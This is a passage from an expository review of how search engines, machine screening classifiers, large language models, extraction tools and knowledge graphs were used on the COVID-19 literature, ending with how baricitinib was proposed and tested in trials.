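These are correlations in a small and messy dataset. Only nine runs in Round 2 used the earlier judgments for fine-tuning, and some techniques were used by only one team, so the regression could not distinguish a poor technique from a poor implementation. Many descriptions were also incomplete. The fine-tuning result deserves some trust mainly because it agrees with the rankings.

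### Amazon's and Google's search tools

Most people do not search with academic prototypes. Amazon and Google both launched free search tools for CORD-19 in the spring of 2020. Neither company entered its public tool in TREC-COVID or published a formal evaluation of it. Soni and Roberts (2020), in *An Evaluation of Two Commercial Deep Learning-Based Information Retrieval Systems*, therefore tested the tools themselves. (Roberts was also one of the organisers of TREC-COVID.)

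Amazon's tool used machine learning to label symptoms, diseases and treatments in the papers before indexing them. Google's combined BERT with keyword matching. In the first week of May, Soni and Roberts searched both tools for the 30 Round 1 topics, first using only the question and then adding the narrative. They compared the results with those of the five Round 1 runs with the best bpref scores.

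Soni and Roberts took several steps to make the comparison fair. By May the companies' tools were probably searching a newer release of CORD-19, so they dropped every result that was not in the April release. The tools returned at most 100 documents per query, so they cut all the systems' lists to the same length for each topic, about 43 documents on average. The tools had also returned documents that no TREC-COVID assessor had judged, which would have counted as irrelevant. Two TREC-COVID assessors therefore judged 141 of these, so that every document in the tools' top ten had a judgment. Without these corrections, the companies' scores were much lower.

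| System | Relevant among the first five results | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| sabir, best run | 78% | 0.611 |
| Amazon, question and narrative | 72% | 0.558 |
| sabir, second run | 67% | 0.556 |
| Google, question and narrative | 61% | 0.511 |

Sabir's best run beat both tools on every measure. Soni and Roberts concluded that deploying state-of-the-art methods without data from the event itself "may be dangerous", and that simple methods may be best when so much is uncertain.

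"Dangerous" seems too strong for these numbers. On NDCG@10, Amazon's tool did slightly better than the other four academic runs in the comparison, including sabir's own second run. The gap between the two sabir runs was as large as the gap between sabir's best run and Amazon's tool, although neither sabir run used machine learning. How a team set up its search for this corpus apparently mattered as much as whether it used a neural network. The test covered only 30 topics in one week of May, and the companies could have improved their tools the week after. It does show that a famous name and a newer method did not guarantee better results, and that users had no way to find this out until somebody outside the companies checked.

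### Why language models struggled at first

BERT was trained on text written before 2019, and the name "COVID-19" dates from February 2020. The model can still process a new word by splitting it into pieces, but it hasn't learned what the word means or which other words go with it. BM25 can handle new words without training. Once "remdesivir" appears in a few hundred papers, the formula gives it a high weight because it is rare.

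Neural models can also generalise too far. Hall, who worked on Google's tool, reports that it sometimes did worse than a keyword model for this reason. For the ACE2 question, the system should recognise other ways of saying "regulates", but a paper about a different protein is useless however similar its wording. Google therefore combined the two approaches by joining a keyword vector and a neural vector end to end for each document, with a setting for how much each part counted. Hall says this clearly improved results on Google's biomedical tests.

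The other difficulty was training data. Fine-tuning needs many queries with documents that someone has labelled, and in April 2020 there were none for COVID-19, so teams used substitutes. Some fine-tuned on MS MARCO, whose queries came from users of the Bing search engine. Google's set of biomedical questions was small, so the company trained a second model to write a question that a given passage would answer. It ran this model on the passages in CORD-19 and used the resulting pairs as training data. Esteva and colleagues trained their model to predict whether a paragraph cited a paper with a given title, which gave them millions of examples without human labelling.

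These substitutes trained the models on something close to the task, but not on what a medical expert would count as an answer to a question about COVID-19. The roughly 8,700 judgments from Round 1 supplied that. TREC-COVID cannot show how much of the early trouble came from vocabulary and how much from missing judgments, because the teams differed in too many other ways. But the judgments seem to have mattered a lot, since feedback runs already led in Round 2, three weeks after Round 1 closed, and nobody had rebuilt BERT in between.

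### Search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now choose from many AI search tools that cover all of science. The Scholarly Kitchen's *keywords are not dead but discovery is no longer just search* (2026) compares four. Elicit searches by meaning and extracts data for literature reviews, SciSpace helps users search, read and write, Consensus answers questions from peer-reviewed studies, and Scite classifies citations by whether they support or contrast with the work they cite. The retrieval models in such tools have improved greatly since 2020. Velev's *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) tested 33 retrieval methods on the same datasets. On BEIR, a group of 14 public test collections that includes TREC-COVID, BM25 averaged 0.427 on NDCG@10. DPR, one of the earliest embedding models, averaged 0.251, while NV-Embed-v2, the best of the newer ones, averaged 0.612.

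A university team can now also build its own re-ranker. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a competitive one from scratch on public datasets, and did most of the work on a few graphics processors.

Researchers still use the TREC-COVID collection as a test. *DecisionRank* (2026), for example, measures how well models re-rank the first 100 documents from BM25 on seven collections, including this one. NIST's downloadable version, TREC-COVID Complete, combines the judgments of all five rounds. Scores on it are therefore not comparable with the winning Round 5 score of 0.850, which was calculated from new judgments alone.

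However, a high score on TREC-COVID no longer shows that a model can search the literature on a new disease, which was the difficulty in April 2020. A language model trained in 2025 has been trained on a large amount of text about COVID-19, including terms such as "remdesivir". Researchers have also had the relevance judgments since 2020, and some train their models on parts of BEIR. Testing how well a current model would perform in the first month of a new epidemic would require a subject that emerged after its training ended.

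The match between training and use still seems to matter. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), a comparison from November, a small re-ranker trained on MS MARCO ranked 24th of 31 systems on tests drawn from MS MARCO and 28th or lower on every other group of tests. *MuninAI* (2026) reports that on 300 scientific claims BM25 scored 0.652 and SPECTER, an older embedding model trained on scientific papers, only 0.479. On questions about machine learning, a newer embedding model beat BM25 by 0.485 to 0.378 and found 83% of the relevant papers in its first 100 results, against 70% for BM25. Review teams need that higher recall, but the same comparison warns that the ranking may differ in other fields.

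A search agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Lin and colleagues describe how it typically breaks a question into parts, searches for each one, reads the results and searches again with new queries to fill the gaps. In effect, it supplies its own relevance feedback by assessing documents as it goes and using them to guide further searches. In 2020, that feedback required dozens of human assessors and a wait of two or three weeks.

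Surprisingly, the agents of early 2026 often did best with BM25 as their search tool. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built a test with 1,200 questions and 200,000 scientific papers. When they swapped the search tool of one agent, DR Tulu, BM25 beat retrievers based on large language models by about 30%. The agent wrote its queries as strings of keywords, which suit BM25, whereas the neural retrievers worked better with natural language. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) covers two other agents and five retrievers, and BM25 again won in most cases. The neural models did worse because they were trained on queries unlike those that agents write. In that study, re-ranking still raised the agents' accuracy and reduced the number of searches they made.

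This is much the same weakness as in 2020, when neural models trained on one kind of query had to handle another. It should be easier to fix now, because agents can produce unlimited queries for developers to train retrievers on. Both studies date from February 2026, and newer agents may already write better queries.

A review team's choice of tool depends on more than these scores. Tay, who writes about AI search for librarians, observes in *Better AI Search Rubrics* that a researcher in a new field with unsettled terminology, as with long COVID, may need a tool that finds papers a keyword search would miss. But Tay also points out that evidence synthesis needs searches that other people can inspect and repeat. A keyword search on a named release of a corpus returns the same list every time, whereas an agent may run different queries the next time. A team can get some of both repeatability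 and wider coverage by running and reporting a repeatable search, then using an agent to look for eligible papers that it missed.

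## Screening studies by machine

Reviewers have to screen everything their searches return. Wang and Lo's list contained no dedicated tool for this, but review organisations had built some for their own use. Cochrane published a full account of its classifier. In *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (2022), Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues explain how they trained it, where they set its cut-off and which studies it missed.

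Software collected new records for the register daily or weekly and removed duplicates. People then read the titles and abstracts to pick out the primary studies in humans. Volunteers on Cochrane Crowd, a citizen-science website, screened the records from Embase (a biomedical database), and Cochrane's own specialists screened the rest. Many records had no abstract, so the screeners had to look for more information before deciding. At one stage the register was growing by about 4,600 studies a month.

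### Training and calibration

By 18 October 2020 the screeners had labelled 59,513 suitable records, 20,878 as eligible and 38,635 as ineligible. The team used these to train a logistic regression, one of the oldest and simplest methods for sorting things into two classes. It gives a weight to each short sequence of words, up to three words long, and estimates the probability $p$ that a record is eligible:

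$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

In the simplest version, $x_j$ is 1 if sequence $j$ occurs in the title or abstract and 0 if it doesn't, $w_j$ is the weight of that sequence, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the screeners' decisions as closely as possible. Multiplying $p$ by 100 gives the record's score.

As an invented example, suppose $b$ is −1, "we enrolled" has a weight of 2.5 and "patients with COVID-19" has a weight of 1. An abstract with both phrases gets $z = 2.5$ and a score of 92. If "a reply" has a weight of −2.2, a record with only that phrase gets $z = -3.2$ and a score of 4.

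The team still had to choose the score below which the classifier would discard a record. Cochrane requires a recall of at least 99%, whereas a cut-off of 50 would treat missing a study and screening an irrelevant record as equally bad. Thomas, McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies*, explain that Cochrane's search specialists set the 99% requirement for an earlier classifier and gave it priority over saving labour. It was slightly stricter than existing practice, since the search filter that reviewers had long used to find trials had a recall of 98.5%.

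To find the cut-off, Shemilt and colleagues used the classifier to score 16,123 records that people had screened between 19 October and 2 December 2020, of which 6,005 were eligible. A cut-off of 7 kept just over 99% of the eligible records. With this cut-off, the classifier would discard a record only if its estimated chance of being eligible was below about 7%.

This step, called calibration, used records newer than the training records. That matters because a classifier in use has to screen papers published after its training records. Many developers instead split one collection at random into training and test sets, so both sets come from the same weeks.

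### Why the saving was only a quarter

For the final test the team used 4,722 records that people had screened between 4 and 19 January 2021:

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept for people to screen | 2,285 | 1,299 | 3,584 |
| Discarded | 25 | 1,113 | 1,138 |
| Total | 2,310 | 2,412 | 4,722 |

Recall was 98.9% (2,285 of 2,310), just below the target. Precision was 64% (2,285 of 3,584). The screeners would have had 1,138 fewer records to read, a reduction of 24.1%.

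A quarter may seem a poor return on nearly 60,000 labelled records, but the register's searches were already quite precise. Almost half of the test records were eligible, so even a perfect classifier could have discarded only the other 51%. If $E$ is the share of records that are eligible, $D$ the share of ineligible records that the classifier discards and $R$ its recall, then

$$\text{saving} = D(1-E) + (1-R)E = 0.461 \times 0.511 + 0.011 \times 0.489 = 0.241.$$

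The saving had been 29.1% on the calibration records. It fell because the share of eligible records rose from 37% to 49%. The classifier was equally good at identifying ineligible records both times, with $D$ at 46%. In a review where only 5% of the records are eligible, the same classifier performance would save about 44%.

The recall target was the other limit. Shemilt and colleagues published how many test records fell into each band of scores, which makes it possible to work out what other cut-offs would have done:

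| Cut-off | Eligible records lost | Recall | Precision | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the one used) | 25 | 98.9% | 64% | 24% |
| 10 | 33 | 98.6% | 68% | 29% |
| 20 | 96 | 95.8% | 77% | 39% |
| 50 | 321 | 86.1% | 89% | 52% |

Cochrane's rule excluded a cut-off of 10 because that cut-off would have kept only 98.5% of the eligible calibration records. It would have left 233 fewer records to read but lost eight more, which looks like a good trade-off.

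Cochrane put the classifier into use in late January 2021, and it reduced screening by about 20–25%, as expected from the test. The team also used its scores to decide which remaining records to read first, but this worked less well. Records with high scores were almost always eligible, but they were often observational studies rather than the treatment trials Cochrane most wanted, probably because observational studies dominated the training data.

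### The 25 lost records and drift

Of the 25 eligible records that the classifier discarded, 12 had only a title, and four of those were corrections or replies to studies already in the register. Only two of the 25 concerned an intervention. One was about a randomised trial but did not report its results, and the other was about students' mental health during the pandemic. Most of the rest were observational studies of how the pandemic had affected health services or particular groups of people, so a review of COVID-19 treatments would have lost nothing important by missing the 25 records.

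Three records are more worrying than the others because they were about mutations of the virus. Shemilt and colleagues think the training data, which came from the first months of the pandemic, probably contained no studies of this kind. Britain announced the Alpha variant in mid-December 2020, after the team had finished collecting the training and calibration records. A logistic regression has no weight for a phrase that never occurred in its training data, so it scores a paper containing that phrase on its other words.

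This is called drift, and it happens when the literature changes but the classifier stays the same. Three misses in 2,310 barely affect recall. But if studies of variants had grown to a tenth of all eligible records and the classifier had missed a third of them, overall recall would have fallen only to about 96%, while anyone reviewing the evidence on variants would have lost a third of it. Nobody would have noticed during the daily work, because people don't read the records that a classifier discards.

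Shemilt and colleagues therefore call for periodic retraining, each time with new training, calibration and test records from three consecutive periods. This offsets some of the labour saved, because people temporarily have to screen every record again, including those with low scores. If the team retrained only on records that the old classifier had kept, the new one would have little chance to learn what the old one was missing.

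### Other classifiers, crowds and active learning

The EPPI Centre at University College London and a group at the University of York maintained a living map of COVID-19 research for the UK Department of Health and Social Care. By the time Cochrane built a classifier, their team already had one that discarded low-scoring records. The two projects pooled their experience but could not simply share one classifier because their eligibility criteria differed. A classifier trained on one project's decisions reproduces that project's criteria and any mistakes its screeners made.

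Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials had an easier task in this respect, because what counts as a randomised trial doesn't depend on the disease. Thomas and colleagues trained it on 280,620 records that Cochrane Crowd had labelled, and calibrated it on 49,025 records that specialists had checked against the full papers in 2000 and 2001. At 99% recall its precision was 8%, compared with 64% for the COVID-19 classifier. It still discarded 58% of the records, because only about 3% of them reported trials. A screening tool can therefore save a lot of work despite low precision, so precision alone is a poor guide to whether the tool is worth having.

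In a further test on 44,007 studies from published Cochrane reviews, the classifier found 99.5%. The 224 it missed were mostly old. Its training records dated from 2014 to 2016, and the abstracts of earlier trials often didn't state the design clearly. A classifier can therefore lose accuracy on records older than its training data, as well as on newer ones. Thomas and colleagues excluded records with little or no abstract from this test, since recall fell to 94% with them included, and Cochrane sends such records straight to people. The COVID-19 classifier scored records that had only a title, and these made up about half of the studies it missed.

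Cochrane Crowd is an alternative to a classifier. Several volunteers label each record, and an algorithm combines their answers into a decision. The crowd identified randomised trials with recall and precision both above 99%. Volunteers can apply a new criterion as soon as someone explains it to them, but they need time and their number is limited. Cochrane uses both methods. The trial classifier first removes the records least likely to be randomised trials, which spared the crowd 185,039 of 449,480 records in 2018.

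Active learning suits a team that is starting a review and has no labelled records. It applies relevance feedback to screening. After each batch of decisions, the software moves the remaining records that are most likely to be eligible to the top of the list. ASReview is a well-known tool that does this. The method copes with drift better than a fixed classifier because it keeps learning from new decisions. Deciding when to stop is difficult, because once eligible records become rare, the team has to guess whether the unread part of the list contains any more. Cochrane, by contrast, could measure its cut-off against thousands of records that had already been classified.

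### Screening by large language models

A team can give a large language model the eligibility criteria in ordinary words, without first labelling thousands of examples. This would have been very useful in 2020. Cochrane ran its first search for the register on 20 March but did not have a working classifier until ten months later, when the worst of the evidence shortage had passed.

As with TREC-COVID, the answers may have been in a model's training data, because a published review lists its included studies. To avoid this, Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) used four reviews published after their models' training had ended in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran the test in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* within their own review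 of how people interpret one another's gaze. They ran it before anyone had decided which studies were eligible, so the models might have been trained on some of the papers but not on the decisions.

In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025) developed their prompts using the early records of a living review of depression treatments, then tested them on two later updates. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) used 24 finished reviews from 2017 to 2023, which may well have been in their models' training data.

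| Study | Models | Test records | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homiar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 501, two updates | 3 of 3 studies finally included | 4% |
| Adam and colleagues | Two Llama 3 models, Mistral Large | 702, four reviews | 84% on average | 19% on average |
| Figalová and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and 3.1 | 1,131, one new review | 66–84% | About 56% for GPT-5.4 in batches |
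| Huotala and colleagues | Eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,726, 24 reviews | 33–48% | 57–75% |

The lowest recall came from the reviews that the models might have seen, so leaked answers can't explain much of the spread. The review itself seems to matter more than the model. In an earlier part of their study, Huotala and colleagues ran nine models on all 34,528 records from the 24 reviews, and the share of eligible papers the models missed ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another. Newer models did no better on the smaller sample, where the eight newer ones missed 59% of the eligible papers and seven older ones missed 49%. But most of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, and later models may do better.

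Medical reviews of treatments often have sharper criteria, and some results for them are much better. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* reports that Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given prompts that prioritised recall, achieved 90–100% recall on five medical reviews, some of them still in progress. But recall can be lower on other medical reviews. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) reports 72% recall and 79% precision on reviews of seven epidemic pathogens, including the SARS and MERS viruses.

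Some errors come from how a model interprets a single term. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) examined disagreements between models and people in six literature reviews on software. One model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it did not count the company as part of the software industry, while the human screener counted any company that develops software. Models also tended to exclude papers whose abstracts did not name the topic, while people kept them in case the full text was relevant.

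Changing the prompt shifts the balance between recall and precision more than it improves both. When Adam and colleagues tried 515 prompts, adding the review's eligibility criteria raised precision but cut recall by nearly five percentage points. The prompt with the highest recall, 98.8%, was "You are a world-class clinical researcher." It didn't say what to select, and the models given it kept more than 90% of the ineligible records, so it saved almost no work. Huotala and colleagues found that rewriting unclear criteria raised recall only slightly.

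Prompts written carefully for a single review may work better. Homiar and colleagues spent about 30–40 hours developing theirs, using 1,045 labelled records. They phrased criteria as true-or-false questions and named particular drugs. The prompts would have saved 79% and 86% of the screening in the two updates, compared with 40% for logistic regression in an informal test.

Their perfect recall should be read with some caution, however, because a model that finds only 37% of eligible studies would still find three out of three about one time in 20. The same prompts also kept all 60 eligible studies among the earlier records set aside for testing, which is better evidence but still compatible with a true recall of about 95%. To support a claim of 99% recall, a team needs to test roughly 300 eligible records without missing any. Cochrane had thousands, but most reviews include fewer than 300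 studies.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be badly misleading in screening. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) gives the example of a model that was 96% accurate even though it rejected all 4,496 records in a review, including the 172 relevant ones.

A model given the same prompt twice may miss different studies each time. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice under the same conditions, in batches of about 100 records. Recall was almost identical, but 29 of the 316 eligible studies passed screening in only one run. When they gave the model all 1,131 records at once, recall dropped from 83% to 67%. A logistic regression avoids both problems because it scores each record separately and always gives the same record the same score.

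In that study, the lead reviewer and a team of four assistants each found 82–83% of the eligible studies, and the model did about as well when run in batches. True recall was probably lower for all three, because the count of eligible studies includes only those kept by at least one of two human and two model screenings. The lead reviewer spent nearly 20 hours on the task, while a batch run needed 12–24 minutes of someone's attention.

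Cochrane's rule of two independent screeners suggests pairing a model with a human reviewer. If a record went forward whenever either screener kept it, the reviewer and the assistants found 310 of the 316 studies. The reviewer and GPT-5.4 found 307, with almost the same number of full papers to read. Two runs of GPT-5.4 found only 276, because they mostly missed the same studies.

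## Extracting facts, answering questions and proposing drugs

After screening, reviewers extract data from the eligible papers. The extraction programs of 2020 typically worked in steps. Entity recognition marked the words that named a drug, disease, gene or outcome. Linking then matched each name to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "dexamethasone" and the brand name "Decadron" counted as one drug. Relation extraction identified how two entities were connected, such as a drug treating a disease. Finally, the program wrote the results into a table.

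*Automatic Textual Evidence Mining in COVID-19 Literature* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes EvidenceMiner, a system that finds entities and relations without hand-labelled training data. It uses existing biomedical databases to recognise names, then looks for recurring patterns such as "CHEMICAL inhibit DISEASE". To answer a query, it scores sentences on shared words, shared entities and matching patterns, and averages the three scores. In a test on PubMed papers, experts wrote 50 statements and graded the first ten sentences that EvidenceMiner and BM25 returned for each. EvidenceMiner scored 0.889 on NDCG@10, and BM25 scored 0.746. The gap might be smaller on other questions, because the statements all described relationships between genes, chemicals and diseases, which suit EvidenceMiner's patterns.

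Finding a relevant sentence is easier than recording correctly what it says. Here is an invented sentence of the kind that trial reports are full of:

> Among patients who did not need oxygen, 6 mg of the steroid daily did not significantly reduce deaths within 28 days (rate ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.25).

A rate ratio of 0.95 means that deaths were 5% less frequent with the steroid. The confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, here from 28% fewer deaths to 25% more. A program looking for "CHEMICAL reduce OUTCOME" would find a match, and it could go wrong in several ways:

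| Detail lost | Words that carry it | What the table would then imply |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "did not" | The steroid reduces deaths |
| Subgroup | "Among patients who did not need oxygen" | The result holds for all patients |
| Dose | "6 mg … daily" | The result holds at any dose |
| Uncertainty | "0.72 to 1.25" | The trial ruled out a benefit |

Dropping the negation reverses the finding, but a reader who checks the sentence will notice at once. The last error, concluding that the steroid fails in these patients, is harder to spot, and people make it too. The trial was too small to show whether the steroid works for them.

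### The Kaggle challenge

The Kaggle challenge that accompanied CORD-19 began with nine open questions on topics such as transmission, diagnosis and treatment. Wang and Lo report that Round 1 drew more than 500 submissions. Medical experts had to assess them by hand, which took a lot of time, and the submissions varied so much that they were hard to compare.

For Round 2, the organisers turned each question into a table. Medical experts chose the columns, and participants filled them in from CORD-19. A table of risk factors, for instance, needed measures of severity and fatality, and one on incubation needed ranges of time. This resembles the data extraction that reviewers do. It was also easier to assess, because an expert can compare a cell with the paper it came from. Choosing the columns took medical knowledge that most participants lacked, so it was probably a better use of the experts'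 time than reading 500 submissions that mixed prose and code. Other teams later used the finished tables to build tests for question-answering systems.

*Can Text Mining Create New Knowledge About COVID-19?*, by Dobolyi, Meyers and Goldfrank of IQT Labs, reviews the Round 1 entries on treatments. IQT Labs is part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The three had competed in the same task and had not won, so they were not neutral, but their main complaint is easy to check. They found no experiment in the submissions that tested whether the answers were reliable. They also could not tell whether the judges had a systematic way to assess reliability.

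They therefore tested their own entry, which built a network of treatments and related concepts from sentences that mentioned drugs. They checked it against nine treatments from an independent survey of the literature, and it missed four. Two of these, sarilumab and siltuximab, never appeared in the articles it processed, because limited computing power had restricted the team to preprints. The winning entry, which used the full dataset, found siltuximab but missed blood plasma and treatments that suppress interleukin-6 (a protein involved in inflammation).

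The team then ran both methods on the same abstracts and drug lists. Their method found more of the nine treatments, but only the winner's found heparin, which prevents blood clots. Heparin wasn't on the drug lists, but the winner had sensibly searched for chemicals as well. It wasn't in the benchmark either, so the winner got no credit for finding it. Researchers can use a benchmark of known treatments to see what a program missed, but not to judge whether its new suggestions are useful. Dobolyi and colleagues concluded that people still produced the best summaries, and that paying graduate students to read papers might be more reliable and effective for the time being.

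### Answering questions and checking claims

Most of the entries that Dobolyi and colleagues looked at were question-answering systems. The usual design in 2020 was extractive: the system copied its answer from a paper. A search engine first finds some passages. A language model then reads the question together with a passage and gives each word $i$ two scores, $s_i$ for being the first word of the answer and $e_i$ for being the last. The answer is the stretch of text from word $i$ to word $j$ with the highest total:

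$$\max_{i \le j} \; (s_i + e_j)$$

A system that only copies can't invent a number, but it can easily copy one that answers a different question. Dobolyi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how deadly the coronavirus is, wanting to know the risk to a young child who catches it. They note that the system might return the share of diagnosed patients who die, which could differ a hundredfold from the figure the user wants.

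The developers of covidAsk, in *Answering Questions on COVID-19 in Real-Time* (2020), name the lack of data for training and evaluation as their main difficulty. Several groups tried to supply some:

| Dataset | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CovidQA | Find the answer within an article | 124 question–article pairs |
| COVID-QA | Find the answer within an article | 2,019 questions with answers |
| COUGH | Match a question to an entry on a page of frequently asked questions | About 16,000 entries and 1,236 queries |
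| EPIC-QA | Find and rank answer passages | The CORD-19 release from TREC-COVID's fourth round, plus government health pages |

*Rapidly Bootstrapping a Question Answering Dataset for COVID-19* (Tang, Nogueira and colleagues, 2020) presents CovidQA as a stopgap. Five curators built it from 85 articles by writing questions from the Kaggle categories and locating the answers by hand, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Action* (2020). The dataset is too small to train a model on and allows only a rough comparison between two models. With 124 questions, the score of a system that answers half correctly has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. *A COVID-19 Search Engine (CO-SE) with Transformer-based Architecture* (2022) reports that COVID-QA, a separate dataset, is much larger and that volunteer biomedical experts marked its answers.

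In *COUGH*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that the best model had a precision of only 48.8% in its first five results. The task should have been easier than the others, because the answers were already written on 55 websites, such as the World Health Organization's.

EPIC-QA tested whether answers were complete as well as correct. Its assessors gave an answer credit for each "nugget" it covered, meaning each separate fact that a full answer should contain. This matters for questions such as "What are the symptoms?", because an answer that names only one symptom may be correct but is incomplete.

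Claim checking starts from a statement instead of a question. SciFact's COVID-19 system retrieves papers with Covidex's search engine, uses a language model to pick out sentences relevant to the claim, and labels each pairing as "supported" or "refuted". An error at any step spoils the result, and some sentences don't fit either label. When Wang and colleagues asked EvidenceMiner about masks, it returned one sentence saying that masks prevent transmission by saliva droplets and another saying there was no evidence that surgical masks prevent infection. They describe these as opposite opinions, but the second only reports that nobody had yet shown a benefit. A checker that marks it as refuting the claim makes the same mistake about uncertainty as in the invented steroid sentence.

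For trials, Wang and Lo point to Trialstreamer, which has a COVID-19 section and lets users search by population, intervention and outcome. This is closer to how a reviewer frames a question, though the reviewer still has to extract the numbers.

### From facts to a network of facts

A knowledge graph stores extracted facts as a network in which each node is a thing, such as a drug, protein or disease, and each link is a relationship, such as "inhibits" or "causes". This structure suits drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. If one paper shows that a drug blocks a protein and another shows that a virus needs that protein, the graph connects the drug to the virus even if no author has read both papers.

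Researchers can query the graph for a particular pattern, or they can train a model to predict missing links. TransE, one of the simplest such models, gives each drug, disease and relationship a vector. Training moves the vectors so that for every known fact the drug's vector $h$ plus the relationship's vector $r$ lands near the disease's vector $t$. The model then ranks every drug as a treatment for COVID-19 by

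$$\text{score} = -\lVert h + r - t \rVert .$$

A drug scores well if its known links resemble those of drugs that treat similar diseases. This may be a good reason to test it, but the score doesn't account for whether the drug reaches the right tissue at a tolerable dose.

Checking such rankings is difficult when nobody knows which drugs work. *Molecular-evaluated and explainable drug repurposing for COVID-19 using ensemble knowledge graph embedding* compared its 100 highest-ranked drugs with 31 that were already in COVID-19 trials. Ten of the 31 were among the 100, and they filled the top ten places. The ranking therefore agreed well with the people who chose which drugs to test, but this doesn't show that its drugs work, because some of the drugs those people chose failed.

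Martinc, Škrlj and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 therapy target discovery with context-aware literature mining*, had a somewhat better way to check their results. They looked for proteins that a drug might target by finding words that CORD-19 papers used in similar contexts to ACE2 and TMPRSS2, two proteins that help the virus enter cells. They then compared their candidates with 2,802 proteins from a laboratory study of infected cells, published two weeks after their version of the corpus. Only 11 of the first 100 candidates were on the laboratory list. When they started from two proteins on that list instead, the number rose to 22. The team accepts that many of the remaining candidates probably have no role in the disease.

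### Baricitinib

Baricitinib, a pill for rheumatoid arthritis, is the best-known success of this kind of work. BenevolentAI, a London company, proposed it for COVID-19 in February 2020. The fullest account is *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* (Smith, Oechsle and colleagues, 2021), which the company's own staff wrote after the results of the first large trials were out.

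The company already had a large knowledge graph for discovering drugs, but in January 2020 it contained little about the new virus. Software extracted about 40,000 relationships from the recent coronavirus literature and added them to the graph. The scientists searched the graph for the human proteins most associated with the infection and drew the 556 results as a network. They then revised the network three times, using further literature searches to add proteins or narrow the selection.

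In the second version, the scientists noticed a small cluster of proteins involved in endocytosis, the process by which a cell takes in material from outside. One of these proteins, AAK1, helps to regulate the process. They guessed that the virus was using this route to enter cells. Because severe COVID-19 also involves an overactive immune response, they looked for one drug that would act on both problems. They searched the graph for approved drugs that bind proteins in the endocytosis cluster and in a cluster for inflammatory signalling, and found 16.

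Experts then narrowed the list. Nine of the drugs bound AAK1 and its relatives too weakly to matter at normal doses. For the others, the question was how much of the drug circulates freely in a patient's blood and how much potency it loses inside living cells. At free concentration $C$, the share of a protein that a drug occupies is roughly

$$\frac{C}{C + K},$$

where $K$ is the concentration that would occupy half of it. Applying this to the figures that Smith and colleagues published, and multiplying $K$ by the loss of potency in cells, gives:

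| Drug | Free concentration (nM) | $K$ for AAK1 (nM) | Loss of potency in cells | Share of AAK1 occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 8 | 11 | 1 to 5 times | 13–42% |
| Baricitinib | 68 | 13 | 2 to 5 times | 51–72% |
| Fedratinib | 170 | 35 | 30 to 100 times | 5–14% |
| Ruxolitinib | 45 | 3,500 | 7 times | Under 1% |

These numbers are rough, because the potency losses come from each drug's main target, not from AAK1, and Smith and colleagues admit that the method isn't very accurate. But the numbers show why the human step mattered. Sunitinib, a cancer drug, binds AAK1 most tightly, so a ranking by binding strength would have put it first. At a normal dose, it would occupy at most about 3% of its best-matched inflammatory target.

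The company says it identified baricitinib within 48 hours. The software connected facts that were already available. *Recent progress in discovery of novel AAK1 inhibitors* notes that another group had reported baricitinib's strong effect on AAK1 in 2016. The scientists supplied the idea of treating infection and inflammation together, chose what to add to the network and judged the doses.

None of this showed that the drug worked in patients. The next evidence was thin. Schultz, Vera and Sinclair (2020), in *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?*, describe tests on infected liver organoids (tiny lab-grown models of an organ) and four patients who improved after taking the drug, and they call for placebo-controlled trials. The main randomised trials followed:

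| Trial | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | Remdesivir with or without baricitinib | Faster recovery; death rate 35% lower, with an interval from 61% lower to 9% higher |
| COV-BARRIER | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 62 of 764 died with the drug, 100 of 761 without |
| ACTT-4 | Baricitinib or dexamethasone, both with remdesivir | Stopped early because it was unlikely to find a difference |
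| RECOVERY | Usual care with or without baricitinib | 514 of 4,148 died with the drug, 546 of 4,008 without |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of baricitinib in November 2020, largely because of ACTT-2, although that trial had not established an effect on deaths. The British RECOVERY trial did establish one. Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2022), in *Baricitinib in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, report a 13% reduction in the death rate after adjusting for age, with a confidence interval from 1% to 23%. Doctors would need to treat about 80 patients to prevent one death. The benefit added to that of existing treatment, since 95% of the patients were already receiving corticosteroids.

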